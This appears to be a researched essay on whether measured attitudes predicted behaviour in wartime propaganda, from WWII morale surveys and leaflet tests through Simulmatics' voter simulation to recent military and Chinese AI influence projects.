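These comparisons are all retrospective. A real forecast requires measuring attitudes first and then waiting to see what people do, as the US Army's Research Branch did before the invasion of Normandy. The opening chapter of the second volume of *The American Soldier* (Stouffer, 1949) covers attitudes before combat and behaviour in it. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC), which sponsored the volumes, describes classified reports from more than 200 studies in the wider programme.

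The researchers questioned 12,295 enlisted men in 108 rifle companies and 34 heavy weapons companies during training. Some questions were about willingness for combat, such as how the soldier felt about getting into an actual battle zone. After the invasion, the researchers counted each company's nonbattle casualties, meaning all medical losses except the killed and wounded. Many of these men had broken down psychologically, so the count roughly indicated how well a company had held up.

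Manning reports a correlation of −0.33 between morale before the invasion and nonbattle casualties, and −0.41 among the heavy weapons companies. The third of rifle companies with the lowest morale scores later lost 62 percent more men to nonbattle causes than the third with the highest. This is useful to a division commander, although a correlation of −0.33 accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation between companies.

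The pattern also appeared among companies within the same regiment, which had often fought in similar conditions. Truman (1951) reports in *The Function in Combat of Attitudes Toward War with Specific Nations* that companies with worse attitudes tended to have more nonbattle casualties in 10 of the 12 regiments. If chance alone had decided the direction in each regiment, ten or more would have shown this pattern only about 2 percent of the time.

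Averaging helped this forecast a good deal. The companies supplied about 87 questionnaires each, so even if only 5 percent of the variation in individual answers lay between companies, the reliability of a company's average would be (87 × 0.05) / (1 + 86 × 0.05), or about 0.82. One man's answers, used to judge his company, would have a reliability of 0.05. The result therefore gives good reason to rank companies by their average attitude, but it is little help in predicting whether a particular private will break down.

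Truman also warns that the correlation doesn't establish a cause. Poor leadership or poor physical condition could have made men reluctant to fight and also put them in hospital. A commander can still use the correlation to identify fragile companies, but a propagandist needs to know the cause, because a message that made soldiers more willing to fight would not help a company whose real problem was poor leadership.

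Only one American study during the war recorded individual men's attitudes in training and later obtained ratings of how the same men had fought. Men with above-average ratings had tended to express better attitudes towards combat beforehand. They had also tended to express better general attitudes towards the war, but Truman reports that this relationship was not statistically reliable. A question about facing the enemy in battle thus predicted combat performance better than one about whether America should have sent supplies to its future allies before Pearl Harbor.

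Easier tests can make an attitude scale look better than it is. *What the Soldier Thinks*, a War Department digest, reported that 52 percent of paratroopers, rangers and flyers scored in the highest group on an index of zeal, compared with 45 percent of a cross section of the Army and 28 percent of prisoners who had gone absent without leave. This is the expected order, but the elite soldiers had already joined their units and the absentees were already in prison when they answered. Imprisonment could easily have lowered a man's zeal. The overlap is also large, since more than a quarter of the absentees scored in the highest group and almost half of the elite soldiers did not.

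Truman reports that in three Pacific divisions, veterans with stronger convictions about the war were more likely to say they were ready for further combat, even when the researchers allowed for how the men rated their own physical condition. This was another easy test, because the men reported both their convictions and their readiness, and a man who wanted to sound like a good soldier could give the approved answer to both questions. Even on this test, hatred of the Japanese had little relationship to readiness among Pacific veterans. Soldiers in the United States and Europe hated the Japanese more than the men fighting them did.

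### Grading hamlets in Vietnam

American officials in Vietnam wanted regular measurements of the whole countryside. Under the Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967, the American adviser in each district graded its hamlets every month from A (most secure) to E, or V if the Viet Cong controlled them. An adviser usually had too many hamlets to know them all well. He also had a stake in the grades, since his job was more or less to improve them.

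The designers recognised the problem of judgement and revised the system. From 1970, advisers answered more factual questions, and a computer calculated the grades using weights that the advisers did not see. This should have made two advisers more likely to give the same hamlet the same grade. But advisers could still answer questions from bad information, and the grades still measured security rather than loyalty. A quiet hamlet may support the government or have reached an understanding with the guerrillas.

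Measures of enemy morale led to a more basic disagreement, which Mai Elliott describes in *RAND in Southeast Asia* (2010). From 1964 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, interviewed Viet Cong prisoners and defectors. Leon Gouré, who took charge of the project, reported that American firepower was wearing the Viet Cong down. His colleague Konrad Kellen studied the interviews and concluded that the enemy would not give up. Because two experienced analysts can draw opposite conclusions from such material, a large number of interviews does not by itself make the findings reliable. At a minimum, a project of this kind should have several people grade the same transcripts independently and report how often they agree.

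### When attitudes lead to action

*Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (Kraus, 1995) combined 88 studies that measured an attitude first and behaviour later, and found an average correlation of 0.38 between the two. This is respectable, given that unreliable measures limit how high an observed correlation can be. With the reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 used earlier, an observed correlation of 0.38 would correspond to a true one of about 0.59.

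Results varied a lot around this average. Kraus found that attitudes predicted behaviour better when people were certain of them, held them steadily and had direct experience of the subject. An attitude towards a specific act also predicted that act better than a general outlook did. This fits the results for the American soldiers, whose feelings about combat predicted their performance more dependably than their opinions about the war did. Correlations were also higher in studies where people reported their own behaviour, perhaps because the same wish to look good affected what they said about both their attitudes and their behaviour.

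*Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) similarly found, across 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants, that attitudes predicted later behaviour more strongly when they came to mind easily and stayed stable. Most enemy soldiers have thought about surrender and feel strongly about it, which should make their behaviour easier to predict. But few have ever tried it, and their views may change quickly when their unit is cut off.

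The most relevant finding for wartime forecasts is that attitudes predict behaviour less well when social pressure is high and the behaviour is difficult. *Which Behaviors Do Attitudes Predict?* (Wallace, Paulson, Lord and colleagues, 2005) analysed 797 studies and estimated a correlation between attitudes and behaviour of 0.41 when pressure and difficulty were both average, and 0.30 when both were one standard deviation above average. A worker who went on strike in Nazi Germany risked prison or death, far more pressure than participants in a typical psychology study face, so the correlation there could easily have been lower still.

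Fear weakens a forecast because it stops people from acting on their beliefs, as it did in Germany, and from revealing them. Fritz notes that a German soldier who criticised the government in a letter could face the death penalty, although many letters passed the censors unopened and men grew bolder as the war went on. Milder pressures can have a similar effect. Truman describes a strong taboo on idealistic talk among American combat troops, so embarrassment may partly explain why they rated patriotism low as a motive.

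Repeating the survey will not expose this sort of error. Someone who is afraid to criticise the government this week will probably be afraid next week too, and will give the same false answer both times. The questionnaire will then appear highly reliable, and an analyst who trusts it may count many people as loyal who would abandon the government as soon as it was safe.

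## Did wartime tests of leaflets and films foretell their effects?

Propagandists could question prisoners about their morale, and could also show them a leaflet and ask what they thought of it. Early in the Italian campaign, the American Fifth Army's propaganda team received a shipment of leaflets about life in British, American and Canadian prison camps. The pictures showed a Canadian camp that had once been a hotel, a camp orchestra, a well-groomed officer in an overstuffed chair, and prisoners playing billiards. According to Herz, everything in the leaflet was true. Before dropping it, the team tested it on German prisoners in an enclosure at Aversa.

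These prisoners were cooperative, and many said they would have surrendered earlier if they had known how well Aversa would treat them. But they refused to believe the pictures of camps in North America, and the team threw the whole shipment away. In further tests, Germans laughed at the claim that prisoners in America got eggs for breakfast, which was also true. Allied leaflet writers eventually settled on the gloomier message that being a prisoner of war was no fun but was better than being dead.

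The usual biases of prisoner evidence make this result more convincing. If even cooperative men who approved of their treatment didn't believe the leaflet, soldiers still in the line almost certainly wouldn't have either. The team would have learned much less from praise, so a prisoner panel is better at catching bad leaflets than at identifying good ones. The Aversa test also didn't measure the leaflets' effects, since nobody dropped the cheerful leaflet on one part of the front and the gloomy one on another.

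Panels of prisoners also could not tell the Allies how German propagandists would exploit a leaflet. After the Allies captured Paris, interrogators correctly found that many Germans expected the war to end soon and feared being shipped to America, because it would take them longer to get home. The Allies overprinted a successful leaflet to say that prisoners would now stay in western France. German propagandists used the change as "proof" that the Allies were shipping prisoners to Siberia instead, and Herz thought this helped to keep up German morale for a time.

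### Revising the Safe-Conduct leaflet

Prisoners also helped improve the Safe-Conduct leaflet, which told Allied front-line soldiers to treat the bearer well. The first edition, from the early days of the Normandy invasion, carried the American seal, the British royal crest and a text in English and German. By the sixth printing, the writers had used prisoners' comments to make six changes. They put the German text above the English and added a note that the English was a translation. They added General Eisenhower's signature, and then spelled out his name because Germans couldn't recognise the signature. They printed the leaflet in red instead of green to make it easier to see on the ground, and added that it was valid for "one or several bearers".

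Each change removed a particular obstacle. Interviews are a good way to find such obstacles, because a prisoner can say reliably that he didn't recognise a signature, but he can't say how many more men would have surrendered if they had recognised it. Herz credits the improvements to continuous testing of the leaflet's effectiveness, which overstates what the interviews could show. The military situation also changed between the first printing and the sixth, so a rise in surrenders wouldn't show that the new design was responsible. To test the colour alone, the Allies would have had to scatter red and green versions at random over similar sectors.

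Herz admitted that intelligence officers could very rarely watch how an enemy unit behaved after it received a particular leaflet. They relied mainly on six other kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | Why it doesn't establish cause |
|---|---|---|
| Number of leaflets found on prisoners | Leaflets arrived and men kept them | A man who has already decided to surrender has a reason to pick one up |
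| Prisoners' memories of leaflets and comments on them | Men noticed and understood them | Prisoners may flatter their captors or misjudge their own motives |
| Cooperative prisoners' reports of favourable discussion behind German lines | Other soldiers were talking about the leaflet | Talk may not lead to action |
| Prisoners' detailed accounts of how they surrendered | The leaflet guided what a man did | He might have surrendered without it |
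| German counter-propaganda about a leaflet, or imitations of it | German propagandists took it seriously | They couldn't measure its effect either |
| German commanders' comments in captured documents | Commanders were worried about it | They may have blamed leaflets for problems with other causes |

None of these can show cause on its own, because none includes a comparison with similar soldiers who received no leaflet. The accounts of surrender come closest. If a man describes holding up the leaflet and following its instructions, it probably affected how he surrendered and may have saved his life. That could justify printing it even if it persuaded nobody to give up. But his account doesn't show whether he would have surrendered without the leaflet, which a forecaster of surrenders would need to know.

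### Recording likes and dislikes

Researchers in the United States had easier access to their audiences. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and Frank Stanton of the broadcaster CBS developed the Program Analyzer, which recorded a listener's reactions to a radio programme second by second. In *Radio Research 1942-1943* (1944), they explain that they wanted to capture a complex and often fleeting experience. A listener who gives an opinion only at the end may have forgotten which passage bored him.

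The Army used the method on *The War*, a series of short films that soldiers saw with the main feature at their base cinema. Lowery and De Fleur write in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* that each viewer had a box with two buttons, one for "like" and one for "dislike". Together, the recordings and questionnaires suggested that soldiers were most interested in real military action and least interested in someone just talking. They stayed interested if a narrator spoke over action, but disliked seeing the same shot twice.

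A producer can use such a record to decide what to cut. However, the device had no neutral button, so a man who pressed nothing might have been indifferent, absorbed or half asleep. More importantly, it recorded whether a man enjoyed a scene, not whether the scene changed his mind. A soldier could press "like" throughout a battle sequence and be no more willing to fight afterwards. Commercial copy tests that rely on audience ratings have the same weakness.

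### The Army's film experiments

Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield of the Army's Research Branch could show a message to some soldiers and withhold it from a comparable group, which leaflet writers could almost never do. The three researchers tested four of the seven *Why We Fight* films, which the Hollywood director Frank Capra made to teach recruits about the war and strengthen their commitment to it.

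Lowery and De Fleur report that the study of *The Battle of Britain* involved 4,200 men, half of whom saw the film. The researchers matched companies on characteristics such as age, region of birth and Army test scores, then showed the film to some and kept the rest as a control group. Of the men, 3,000 answered questionnaires both before and after the showing, and 1,200 answered only afterwards. The main follow-up came a week after the film. To hide the questionnaire's purpose, the researchers described it as a general opinion survey and included unrelated questions.

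The film taught facts very effectively. Seventy-eight percent of the men who had seen it knew that the Germans had failed to bomb British planes on the ground because the British had scattered the planes around the edges of the airfields, compared with 21 percent of the control group. The film also changed how men interpreted events that it covered directly. Seventy percent of the film group credited determined British resistance with preventing a successful invasion, compared with 48 percent of the control group.

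But the film had little effect on broader attitudes. Lowery and De Fleur treat a difference of six percentage points as large enough to rule out chance. The share who thought the British were doing all they could to win the war differed by seven points between the groups, just above that threshold, and other questions about the British showed differences of two or three points. The film also had little effect on motivation. In the control group, 38 percent wanted to join the fighting overseas, compared with 41 percent in the film group. Support for demanding unconditional surrender was 60 percent in one group and 62 percent in the other. The other films produced similar results.

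The researchers considered several explanations for the film's small effects, including that both groups had already encountered its arguments in newspapers and newsreels. That could account for some of them, but it is less convincing for overseas service, because 62 percent of the control group had not said they wanted to go. Family pressure and fear of death or injury may matter more to that decision than a 50-minute film.

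A test that measured only knowledge or approval would have predicted success. Fewer than 10 percent of the men gave any of the films a negative appraisal. Of those asked about *The Battle of Britain*, 65 percent thought it gave a true picture and another 33 percent thought it essentially true though one-sided at times. So the soldiers liked the film, believed it and learned from it, but were hardly more willing to fight. (Even so, some viewers took genuine footage of Hitler and his staff for Hollywood actors, so true material could look false to American soldiers too.)

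The researchers also looked for types of men on whom the films worked better. According to the SSRC's summary, only intellectual ability, measured by an Army test or years of schooling, had a consistently close relationship to the effects. Men with a grade-school education averaged 16.3 percent on a 29-item test of facts from the films, compared with 36.6 percent for high-school men and 54.2 percent for college men, according to Lowery and De Fleur. More able men changed their opinions more than less able men did on some questions, but less on others. A forecaster could therefore use a man's schooling to predict how much he would learn, but couldn't safely assume that better-educated men would be easier to persuade.

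### Effects that appeared later

The timing of a test can also change its result. The researchers tested some companies one week after they saw *The Battle of Britain* and others nine weeks after. At nine weeks, the gain in factual knowledge was about half as large, but the effect on opinion was larger for more than half of 15 questions. Hovland and his colleagues called the larger later effect a "sleeper effect", and suggested that men who had discounted the message because they distrusted its source might later remember the message but forget where it came from.

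The nine-week result needs some caution because the early and late measurements came from different companies. On about a third of the opinion questions, the film also appeared to become less persuasive with time.

Hovland and Weiss (1951) tested the explanation more directly. They gave Yale students identical articles attributed to sources that most of the students either trusted or distrusted. An article on atomic submarines, for example, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The main analysis covered the 61 students who attended all three sessions, each of whom read four articles. Immediately after reading, a net 23.0 percent of cases had moved towards the position of a trusted source, compared with 6.6 percent for a distrusted one. Over the next four weeks, the first figure fell by 10.7 percentage points and the second rose by 7.4.

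That leaves 12.3 percent for trusted sources and 14.0 percent for distrusted ones. A test on the first day would have shown an advantage of about 16 points for the trusted source, but after a month it had none. The rise for distrusted sources could partly reflect news that the students heard in the meantime. News is a less likely explanation for the disappearance of the gap, because it should have affected readers of both versions about equally.

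### One side or both?

In early 1945, the Army worried that soldiers were too optimistic about a quick end to the war. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield compared two radio programmes that both argued that defeating Japan would take at least two years after victory in Europe. Programme A gave only the reasons to expect a long war and lasted about 15 minutes. Programme B used the same material but added about four minutes on American advantages and Japanese weaknesses. Their account, which Schramm reprinted, breaks down the results by the men's initial opinions and schooling.

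The researchers first surveyed eight companies in April. The following week they randomly chose one platoon from each company to hear programme A, another to hear programme B and a third to hear neither. They could match before and after questionnaires for 625 men: 214 for each programme and 197 in the control group. For each programme, they counted the men who raised their estimate of how long the war would last by at least half a year, subtracted those who lowered it by at least half a year, and then subtracted the control group's net change.

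| Group of men | Effect of A (one side) | Effect of B (both sides) | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected a war of less than two years | 36 | 48 | +12 |
| Expected a war of two years or more | 52 | 23 | −29 |
| Had not finished high school | 46 | 31 | −15 |
| High-school graduates | 35 | 49 | +14 |
| Not graduates, expected a short war | 44 | 51 | +7 |
| Not graduates, expected a long war | 64 | −3 | −67 |
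| Graduates, expected a short war | 30 | 44 | +14 |
| Graduates, expected a long war | 39 | 54 | +15 |

The two programmes worked about equally well on average, but which one worked better depended heavily on whether a man expected a short war. About three men in four did, so sending A to everyone would produce an effect of roughly 40 points, and sending B to everyone about 42. Giving B to the men who expected a short war and A to the rest would produce (0.75 × 48) + (0.25 × 52) = 49 points, about seven more than the best single message.

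The last four rows weaken the case for choosing a programme by attitude. Among high-school graduates, B was better by about the same margin whatever their initial opinion, so knowing that opinion wouldn't have changed the choice of programme. The reversal comes entirely from men who had not finished high school and already expected a long war. They were roughly an eighth of the sample, so only about 27 of them would have heard each programme. They are also defined partly by schooling, a demographic characteristic, and not by attitude alone.

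The researchers warned that results for such small groups were very unstable, although they calculated that a difference as large as 67 points would occur by chance less than one time in 100. That calculation is too favourable because it doesn't account for this being the most striking of several subgroups, and it treats the men as independent even though they heard the programmes in platoons. The estimated gain of seven points is probably also too high, because the researchers didn't test the rule on new soldiers.

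The researchers decided against repeating the trial at another camp because the news from the Pacific was changing too quickly. Many later comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages wouldn't count as replications unless they checked whether the better version differed between supporters and opponents and, ideally, between levels of schooling. They would also need several pairs of messages, because a single pair of radio programmes can't establish a general rule about arguments, even if the result for that pair is correct. The SSRC's summary similarly argues that a researcher needs a sample of products from each medium to decide whether one is better than another, for the same reason that he needs a sample of people.

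Pretest results can also go out of date quickly, as they did in this trial. In March 1945 the researchers tried both programmes on 347 infantry reinforcements, who thought that B covered the facts more completely than A. In the main experiment in April, soldiers rated B's coverage no better than A's, and if anything slightly worse. The reason seems to be that neither programme discussed whether the Soviet Union would join the war against Japan. Less than a week before the soldiers heard the programmes, the Soviet government had announced that it wouldn't renew its non-aggression pact with Japan. The omission was more noticeable in B because it claimed to consider both sides, and 23 percent of the men who heard B mentioned it, compared with 13 percent of those who heard A.

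The researchers concluded that a two-sided message can backfire if it leaves out an important argument that its audience knows. The ratings support this fairly well, but there is only weak evidence that the omission reduced B's effect on opinion. Among men who expected a short war, B's advantage was 7 points for those counting on a great deal of Russian help and 16 points for the others. With only 66 to 86 men in each group, the 9-point difference could easily be due to chance.

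### Counting surrenders

The Army could run controlled trials on American trainees because it could decide who heard what. Against an enemy, it usually had to go back to questioning prisoners and defectors. American forces did this to judge leaflets in Korea and Vietnam, and after the 1991 Gulf War they asked Iraqi prisoners what part leaflets had played in their surrender. Defectors chose to leave, so they are an even more selective group than prisoners, who may have had no choice about being captured. A defector may be able to explain what made leaving easier, but he can't tell us how the same leaflet affected men who read it and stayed.

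Surrender counts can exaggerate a leaflet's effect because leaflets tend to arrive together with other reasons to give up, even though the counts seem more objective than soldiers' statements because they record behavior. In an invented example, 3 percent of the soldiers in a quiet, well-supplied unit surrender. In another unit, bombing and hunger alone would raise the figure to 20 percent, and a leaflet raises it to 22 percent. If the leaflet falls only on the second unit, an analyst who compares the two will find a difference of 19 points and may credit the leaflet with all of it.

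Interviewing the prisoners wouldn't show how many surrendered because of the leaflet. In a bombed unit of 1,000 men, 220 would surrender, and all of them might truthfully say that they had read it. But 200 would have surrendered without it, so it caused only 20 of the surrenders. Some of the 200 might sincerely name the leaflet as their reason, because it was the last thing they read before they left. Others might say that the enemy had persuaded them rather than admit that they were hungry or frightened.

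To find the leaflet's effect, the analyst needs a comparison unit that was also bombed and hungry but received no leaflet. Ideally, a commander would choose at random which of several similar units got the leaflet first. But wind carries leaflets into other sectors and soldiers pass them on, so some of the comparison units would probably see the leaflet too, and its effect would look smaller than it was. Fighting could also interrupt the trial before there were enough surrenders to compare.

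The leaflet might also work only on men who are hungry or under bombardment, as Linebarger's view of vulnerability would suggest. The extra surrenders would then depend on both the leaflet and the hardship, and there would be no single correct way to divide the credit between them. The analyst can still ask how many more men surrender when a leaflet reaches a unit in that condition, but he can't assume that the same leaflet would increase surrenders in a unit that is well fed and winning.

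In the preface to a 1953 training text, the Operations Research Office, which did research for the US Army, blamed the absence of manuals on a lack of organised knowledge and theory about psychological warfare. It said that this had hampered research, planning and operations. According to *Science of Coercion*, a critical history of the field, the US government spent as much as $1 billion a year on psychological warfare in the early 1950s, while studies of communication and related subjects at universities and think tanks received between $7 million and $13 million a year.

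The same book argues that government money helped establish a view of communication as a tool for persuading or dominating chosen groups. An agency that holds this view and has its own campaigns to defend has little incentive to withhold a message from half of its targets just to learn whether the message works.

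## What happened when campaigns and armies simulated whole populations by type?

In 1959 Ed Greenfield, an advertising executive, founded the Simulmatics Corporation to sell political campaigns an artificial electorate on which candidates could test strategies without exposing real voters to them. According to an NPR review excerpted in Slashdot's *Long Before Cambridge Analytica, Simulmatics Linked Data and Politics*, Greenfield wanted a model that could predict how voters would respond to anything a candidate did or said. He told investors that the company's business would be "estimating probable human behavior by the use of computer technology".

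The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool of MIT chaired its research board, and the psychologist Robert Abelson of Yale helped build the model. The company's first big project was on the 1960 presidential election, in which John F. Kennedy, a Catholic Democrat, ran against Richard Nixon.

### Building 480 kinds of voter

The company did almost no polling of its own. It collected old opinion surveys and election returns going back to 1952, and sorted voters into 480 types and political questions into 52 issue clusters, according to a 2020 New Yorker article by the historian Jill Lepore, excerpted by Bunk. The Saturday Evening Post's *The People Machine* (2018) puts the number of voters surveyed at over 100,000.

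A type combined region, size of town, income, race, religion, sex and party. Digital Trends gives the example "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female". An issue cluster grouped questions about one subject, such as McCarthyism or the hydrogen bomb. The 480 types and 52 clusters formed a grid of 24,960 cells. Each cell recorded how many people of that type had answered questions in that cluster, and how many were for, against or undecided.

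These types combined demographic traits with party and were not psychographic. In America, party is largely a matter of how people identify themselves. *Election Simulation* (1965), a journal article that examined the project, reports that the 1960 electorate was 45 percent Democratic, 31 percent Republican and 24 percent independent by that measure.

Pooling surveys helped solve the problem of small samples. An ordinary national survey of 1,500 people would contain about three people of each type, while 100,000 interviews average a little over 200. But pooling treats a woman interviewed in 1952 as interchangeable with a woman of the same type interviewed in 1958. *Election Simulation* reports that the level of responses varied over time, though tests suggested some linearity across the types. If the types shifted roughly together, old surveys could still show which types were more favourable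 than others, even when they gave the wrong level for all of them.

To forecast a state, the researchers estimated how many voters of each type lived there and took a weighted average across the types. They assumed that people of the same type behaved alike throughout a region, so their forecasts for New York and Maine differed only because the two states had different mixes of types. The assumption let them forecast states where pollsters had interviewed hardly anyone, but it left out any influence from a state's own history or politicians.

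### Voters pulled two ways

In the best-known simulation, Pool and Abelson estimated what would happen if religion became a dominant issue in the campaign. They divided the voter types by party and religion, and applied a different rule to each combination. For Protestant Republicans and Catholic Democrats, whose party and religion favoured the same candidate, they left past preferences largely unchanged. Protestant Democrats were under what political scientists call cross-pressure, because their party favoured Kennedy but their religion might turn them against him. The researchers used old survey questions about voting for a Catholic to estimate how many would defect to Nixon, and they moved some Catholic Republicans to Kennedy. Following earlier studies of voting, they also assumed that people under cross-pressure were more likely to stay at home.

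Suppose, as an invented example, that one voter type contains 1,000 Protestant Democrats, 900 of whom would normally vote for their party, and that a fifth of the type had told pollsters they would not vote for a Catholic. If the same share of the 900 objected, Kennedy would lose 180 of them and keep 720, before any allowance for lower turnout. The prediction would shift towards Nixon in states with many such voters and towards Kennedy in heavily Catholic states.

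Some of the rules had a built-in bias. *Election Simulation* points out that the equation for Protestant Republicans used 1956 as its base. Eisenhower won in a landslide that year, so the equation already included some attraction towards Nixon.

### How accurate was the forecast?

In *The Simulmatics Project* (1961), Pool and Abelson reported a correlation of 0.82 between the simulated and actual Kennedy vote across 32 northern states. All the political data in the simulation dated from October 1958 or earlier. This result is impressive compared with the wartime forecasts. The researchers had fixed rules and numbers, and they could check the simulation against a public election result.

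A correlation of 0.82 needs a benchmark, though, because states differ in stable ways and even a crude forecast will rank some of them correctly. Pool and Abelson compared the simulation with polls that asked people to choose between Kennedy and Nixon at about the time of the simulation's latest data. Those polls' state-by-state results had a correlation of only 0.53 with the outcome.

Past votes would have predicted the 1960 result no better. Leaving out the South, five border states, Alaska and Hawaii also leaves 32 states, and across them the official returns give a correlation of only about 0.4 between the Democratic share in 1956 and Kennedy's share in 1960. The 1956 vote was a poor guide because religion shifted votes by different amounts in different states. The Democratic share rose from about 42 to 64 percent in heavily Catholic Rhode Island, but only from about 34 to 39 percent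 in Kansas.

The simulation therefore improved on assuming a repeat of the last election, but it is less clear how much of that improvement required 480 types. A forecaster without a computer could have started with each state's 1956 vote and added a few points for every extra tenth of the population that was Catholic. The simulation had to beat this rule to justify its complexity, and the rule would probably have done well because the big changes followed religion so closely.

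Correlation also ignores errors in the overall level. If a forecast put Kennedy five points too low in every state, its correlation with the result would not change, but it would have given Nixon Illinois and New Jersey, which Kennedy won by less than one point. *Election Simulation* cites a 1965 letter from Pool saying that weighting states by their electoral votes did not substantially change the correlation or the typical error. That answers the concern that small states drove the result. But a campaign deciding where to spend money would still care more about the error than the correlation.

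### An issue is not a message

Kennedy's campaign wanted to know whether to avoid or confront the subject of his religion. The Saturday Evening Post quotes the company as answering that "the net worst has been done". The company argued that most voters who would desert Kennedy over his religion had already done so, while bitter anti-Catholicism would bring Catholics and people who resented prejudice to his side.

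The simulation forecast what voters would do if one issue, religion, were on their minds. It included no speech, advertisement or leaflet, and the grid held no data on anyone's reaction to one. The campaign therefore could not use it to decide whether Kennedy should appeal to the separation of church and state or to his war record, or whether either appeal would work better with Protestant farmers than with Jewish city-dwellers. Two speeches that raised the same issue would have received the same forecast, even if one was very effective and the other backfired.

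The correlation doesn't validate the advice either. To advise Kennedy to speak openly, the company had to compare an election in which he did so with one in which he kept quiet, and only the first took place. In September 1960 he gave a televised speech on his religion to Protestant ministers in Houston, and in November he narrowly won. If the speech had reduced his vote by two points in every northern state, the simulated order of the states would have matched the result just as well.

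The company's first study similarly used old surveys to describe how support for the Democrats had changed among Black voters in northern cities. The company recommended a strong position on civil rights. The surveys were good evidence of baseline support but weaker evidence of how much a civil-rights plank would change it, because Kennedy had not offered one to any of the respondents.

It is also doubtful that the simulation changed the campaign. Kennedy's press secretary, Pierre Salinger, denied that the campaign had used it. Kennedy had his own full-time pollster, Louis Harris, whose role Altschuler describes. Pool and Abelson conceded that the campaign had followed much of their advice, but not because of their reports, since others were giving the same advice.

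### The founders' case and Lepore's

The founders had a reasonable case. Thousands of expensive interviews lay unused in archives, and a campaign could not commission a new national survey for every strategy it considered. Once clerks had punched the data onto cards, the company could answer a question in about 40 minutes, according to Digital Trends. Pool also had a larger ambition, which was for governments to use the social sciences extensively. *Science of Coercion* quotes him calling this "the only hope for humane government in the future." He argued that officials who could not foresee the consequences of their actions would be brutal and stupid.

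Some Democrats were uneasy from the start. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. shuddered at the thought that a leader shouldn't say something until a machine had cleared it, though he did not want to block a new idea.

Lepore, author of the fullest history of the company, *If Then* (2020), is much harsher. She presents it as a forerunner of today's data-driven prediction industry, but also, in the words of Slashdot's review, as "more often than not, overpromising and under-delivering". Her judgement is compatible with the correlation of 0.82, because Pool and Abelson built a good model of how an electorate would divide over religion, but Greenfield had promised investors a model of how voters would respond to anything a candidate said. That would have required data the company did not have.

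### From voters to villagers

In the mid-1960s the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later renamed DARPA) became a client of Simulmatics. The company opened an office in Saigon and studied subjects including Viet Cong defectors, propaganda and the effect of television in villages. It also assessed the monthly grading of hamlets.

Little of this resembled the 1960 simulation, because South Vietnam had no archive of a hundred thousand comparable interviews, no long series of free elections from which to learn how each type behaved, and no result that would later show whether a forecast was right. The researchers also had to collect opinions through interpreters during a war, from people with good reasons to hide what they thought.

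One of the company's consultants, the psychoanalyst Walter Slote, interviewed four Vietnamese people in depth and traced their hostility to America partly to their relations with their parents. His work is closer to Geoffrey Gorer's wartime theory of Japanese child-rearing than to a computer model. Four people cannot represent a country, and the explanation gives too little weight to what American forces were doing in Vietnam.

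ARPA officials came to think much of the company's work was poor. Lepore and Sharon Weinberger, who wrote *The Imagineers of War* (2017), a history of the agency, describe academics who flew in for short visits, knew little about Vietnam and could not speak the language. ARPA dropped the company, which went bankrupt in 1970. Bad management explains part of this failure, but better managers would still have lacked the data to tell clients what would win over a village.

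### What DARPA and Special Operations Command asked for

DARPA later returned to the subject with far more data in its SocialSim programme, launched in 2017, which paid teams to simulate how information spreads online. Evaluators compared the simulations with withheld records of what users had done on platforms such as GitHub, Reddit and Twitter. This was a proper test of forecasts about who would post or share something and when. But people often share a message because they already agree with it, so predicting shares is not the same as predicting persuasion.

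DARPA's Influence Campaign Awareness and Sensemaking programme, announced in 2020, came closer to psychographic types. It sought tools to help analysts detect foreign influence campaigns and group the people responding to them by attributes such as worldviews, morals and "sacred values". Its stated purpose was to understand other countries' campaigns, not to run American ones. Funded teams have built software that identifies moral language, emotions and concerns in online posts. Researchers can check such software against human readers, but this tests only whether it recognises a moral appeal, not whether the categories predict how people will respond to one.

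US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) has asked for something much closer to Greenfield's original promise. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) describes a list of technologies that SOCOM hoped to buy within five to seven years. One item was a system of AI agents that would write propaganda and test it on "agent‐based replicas of individuals and groups". SOCOM also wanted "comprehensive models of entire societies" on which planners could test scenarios.

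A SOCOM spokesman told The Intercept that the command was pursuing AI-enabled capabilities, that humans would oversee them and that these operations did not target Americans. He did not describe a working model of a society, and the document is a list of things to acquire. Slides from USSOCOM (2025), an overview of the command's science programme, show that a proposal must pass reviews of its relevance, technical merit, priority and funding, and development strategy before it can become a finished product.

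William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the RAND Corporation, told The Intercept that China and Russia already run AI-enabled influence campaigns at scale and that countering them probably requires AI too. An adversary's use of a technique may be a good reason to fund research, but it is not evidence that the technique works. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, worried that officers trying to understand a complicated foreign country would rely on AI output that matched what they wanted to hear.

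His objection is especially serious for a simulated society. Simulmatics at least filled its grid with real voters' answers. If a language model writes the leaflet and also simulates the villagers who read it, a planner's mistaken belief about the villagers can shape both, and the leaflet will then do well in the simulation. SOCOM could guard against this by testing the model's choices on real members of each group. Researchers have begun to study whether language models can pass such a test, using ordinary survey samples.

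### The GoLaxy papers

The best-documented Chinese case is a company called GoLaxy. According to Defense One (2025), an institute linked to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, set it up in 2010. There is no public confirmation that the government directly controls it, though researchers said its papers indicate work with senior intelligence, party and military bodies. (The Intercept describes GoLaxy differently, as software that another Chinese firm created to play the board game Go.)

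GoLaxy says publicly that it gathers data and analyses public sentiment. In 399 leaked pages examined by Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University, it also claims that it can reshape public opinion for the Chinese government and target individual internet users with a "Smart Propaganda System" called GoPro, according to a New York Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. According to Lawfare, the system collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates online personas.

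Fairly good evidence indicates that GoLaxy built part of this. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) reports that the researchers found profiles of thousands of American political figures, and Defense One reports that these include at least 117 sitting members of Congress. But a profile may contain little more than a person's job, contacts and public statements. Its existence doesn't show that the company can predict what would persuade that person, or that it has sent them anything.

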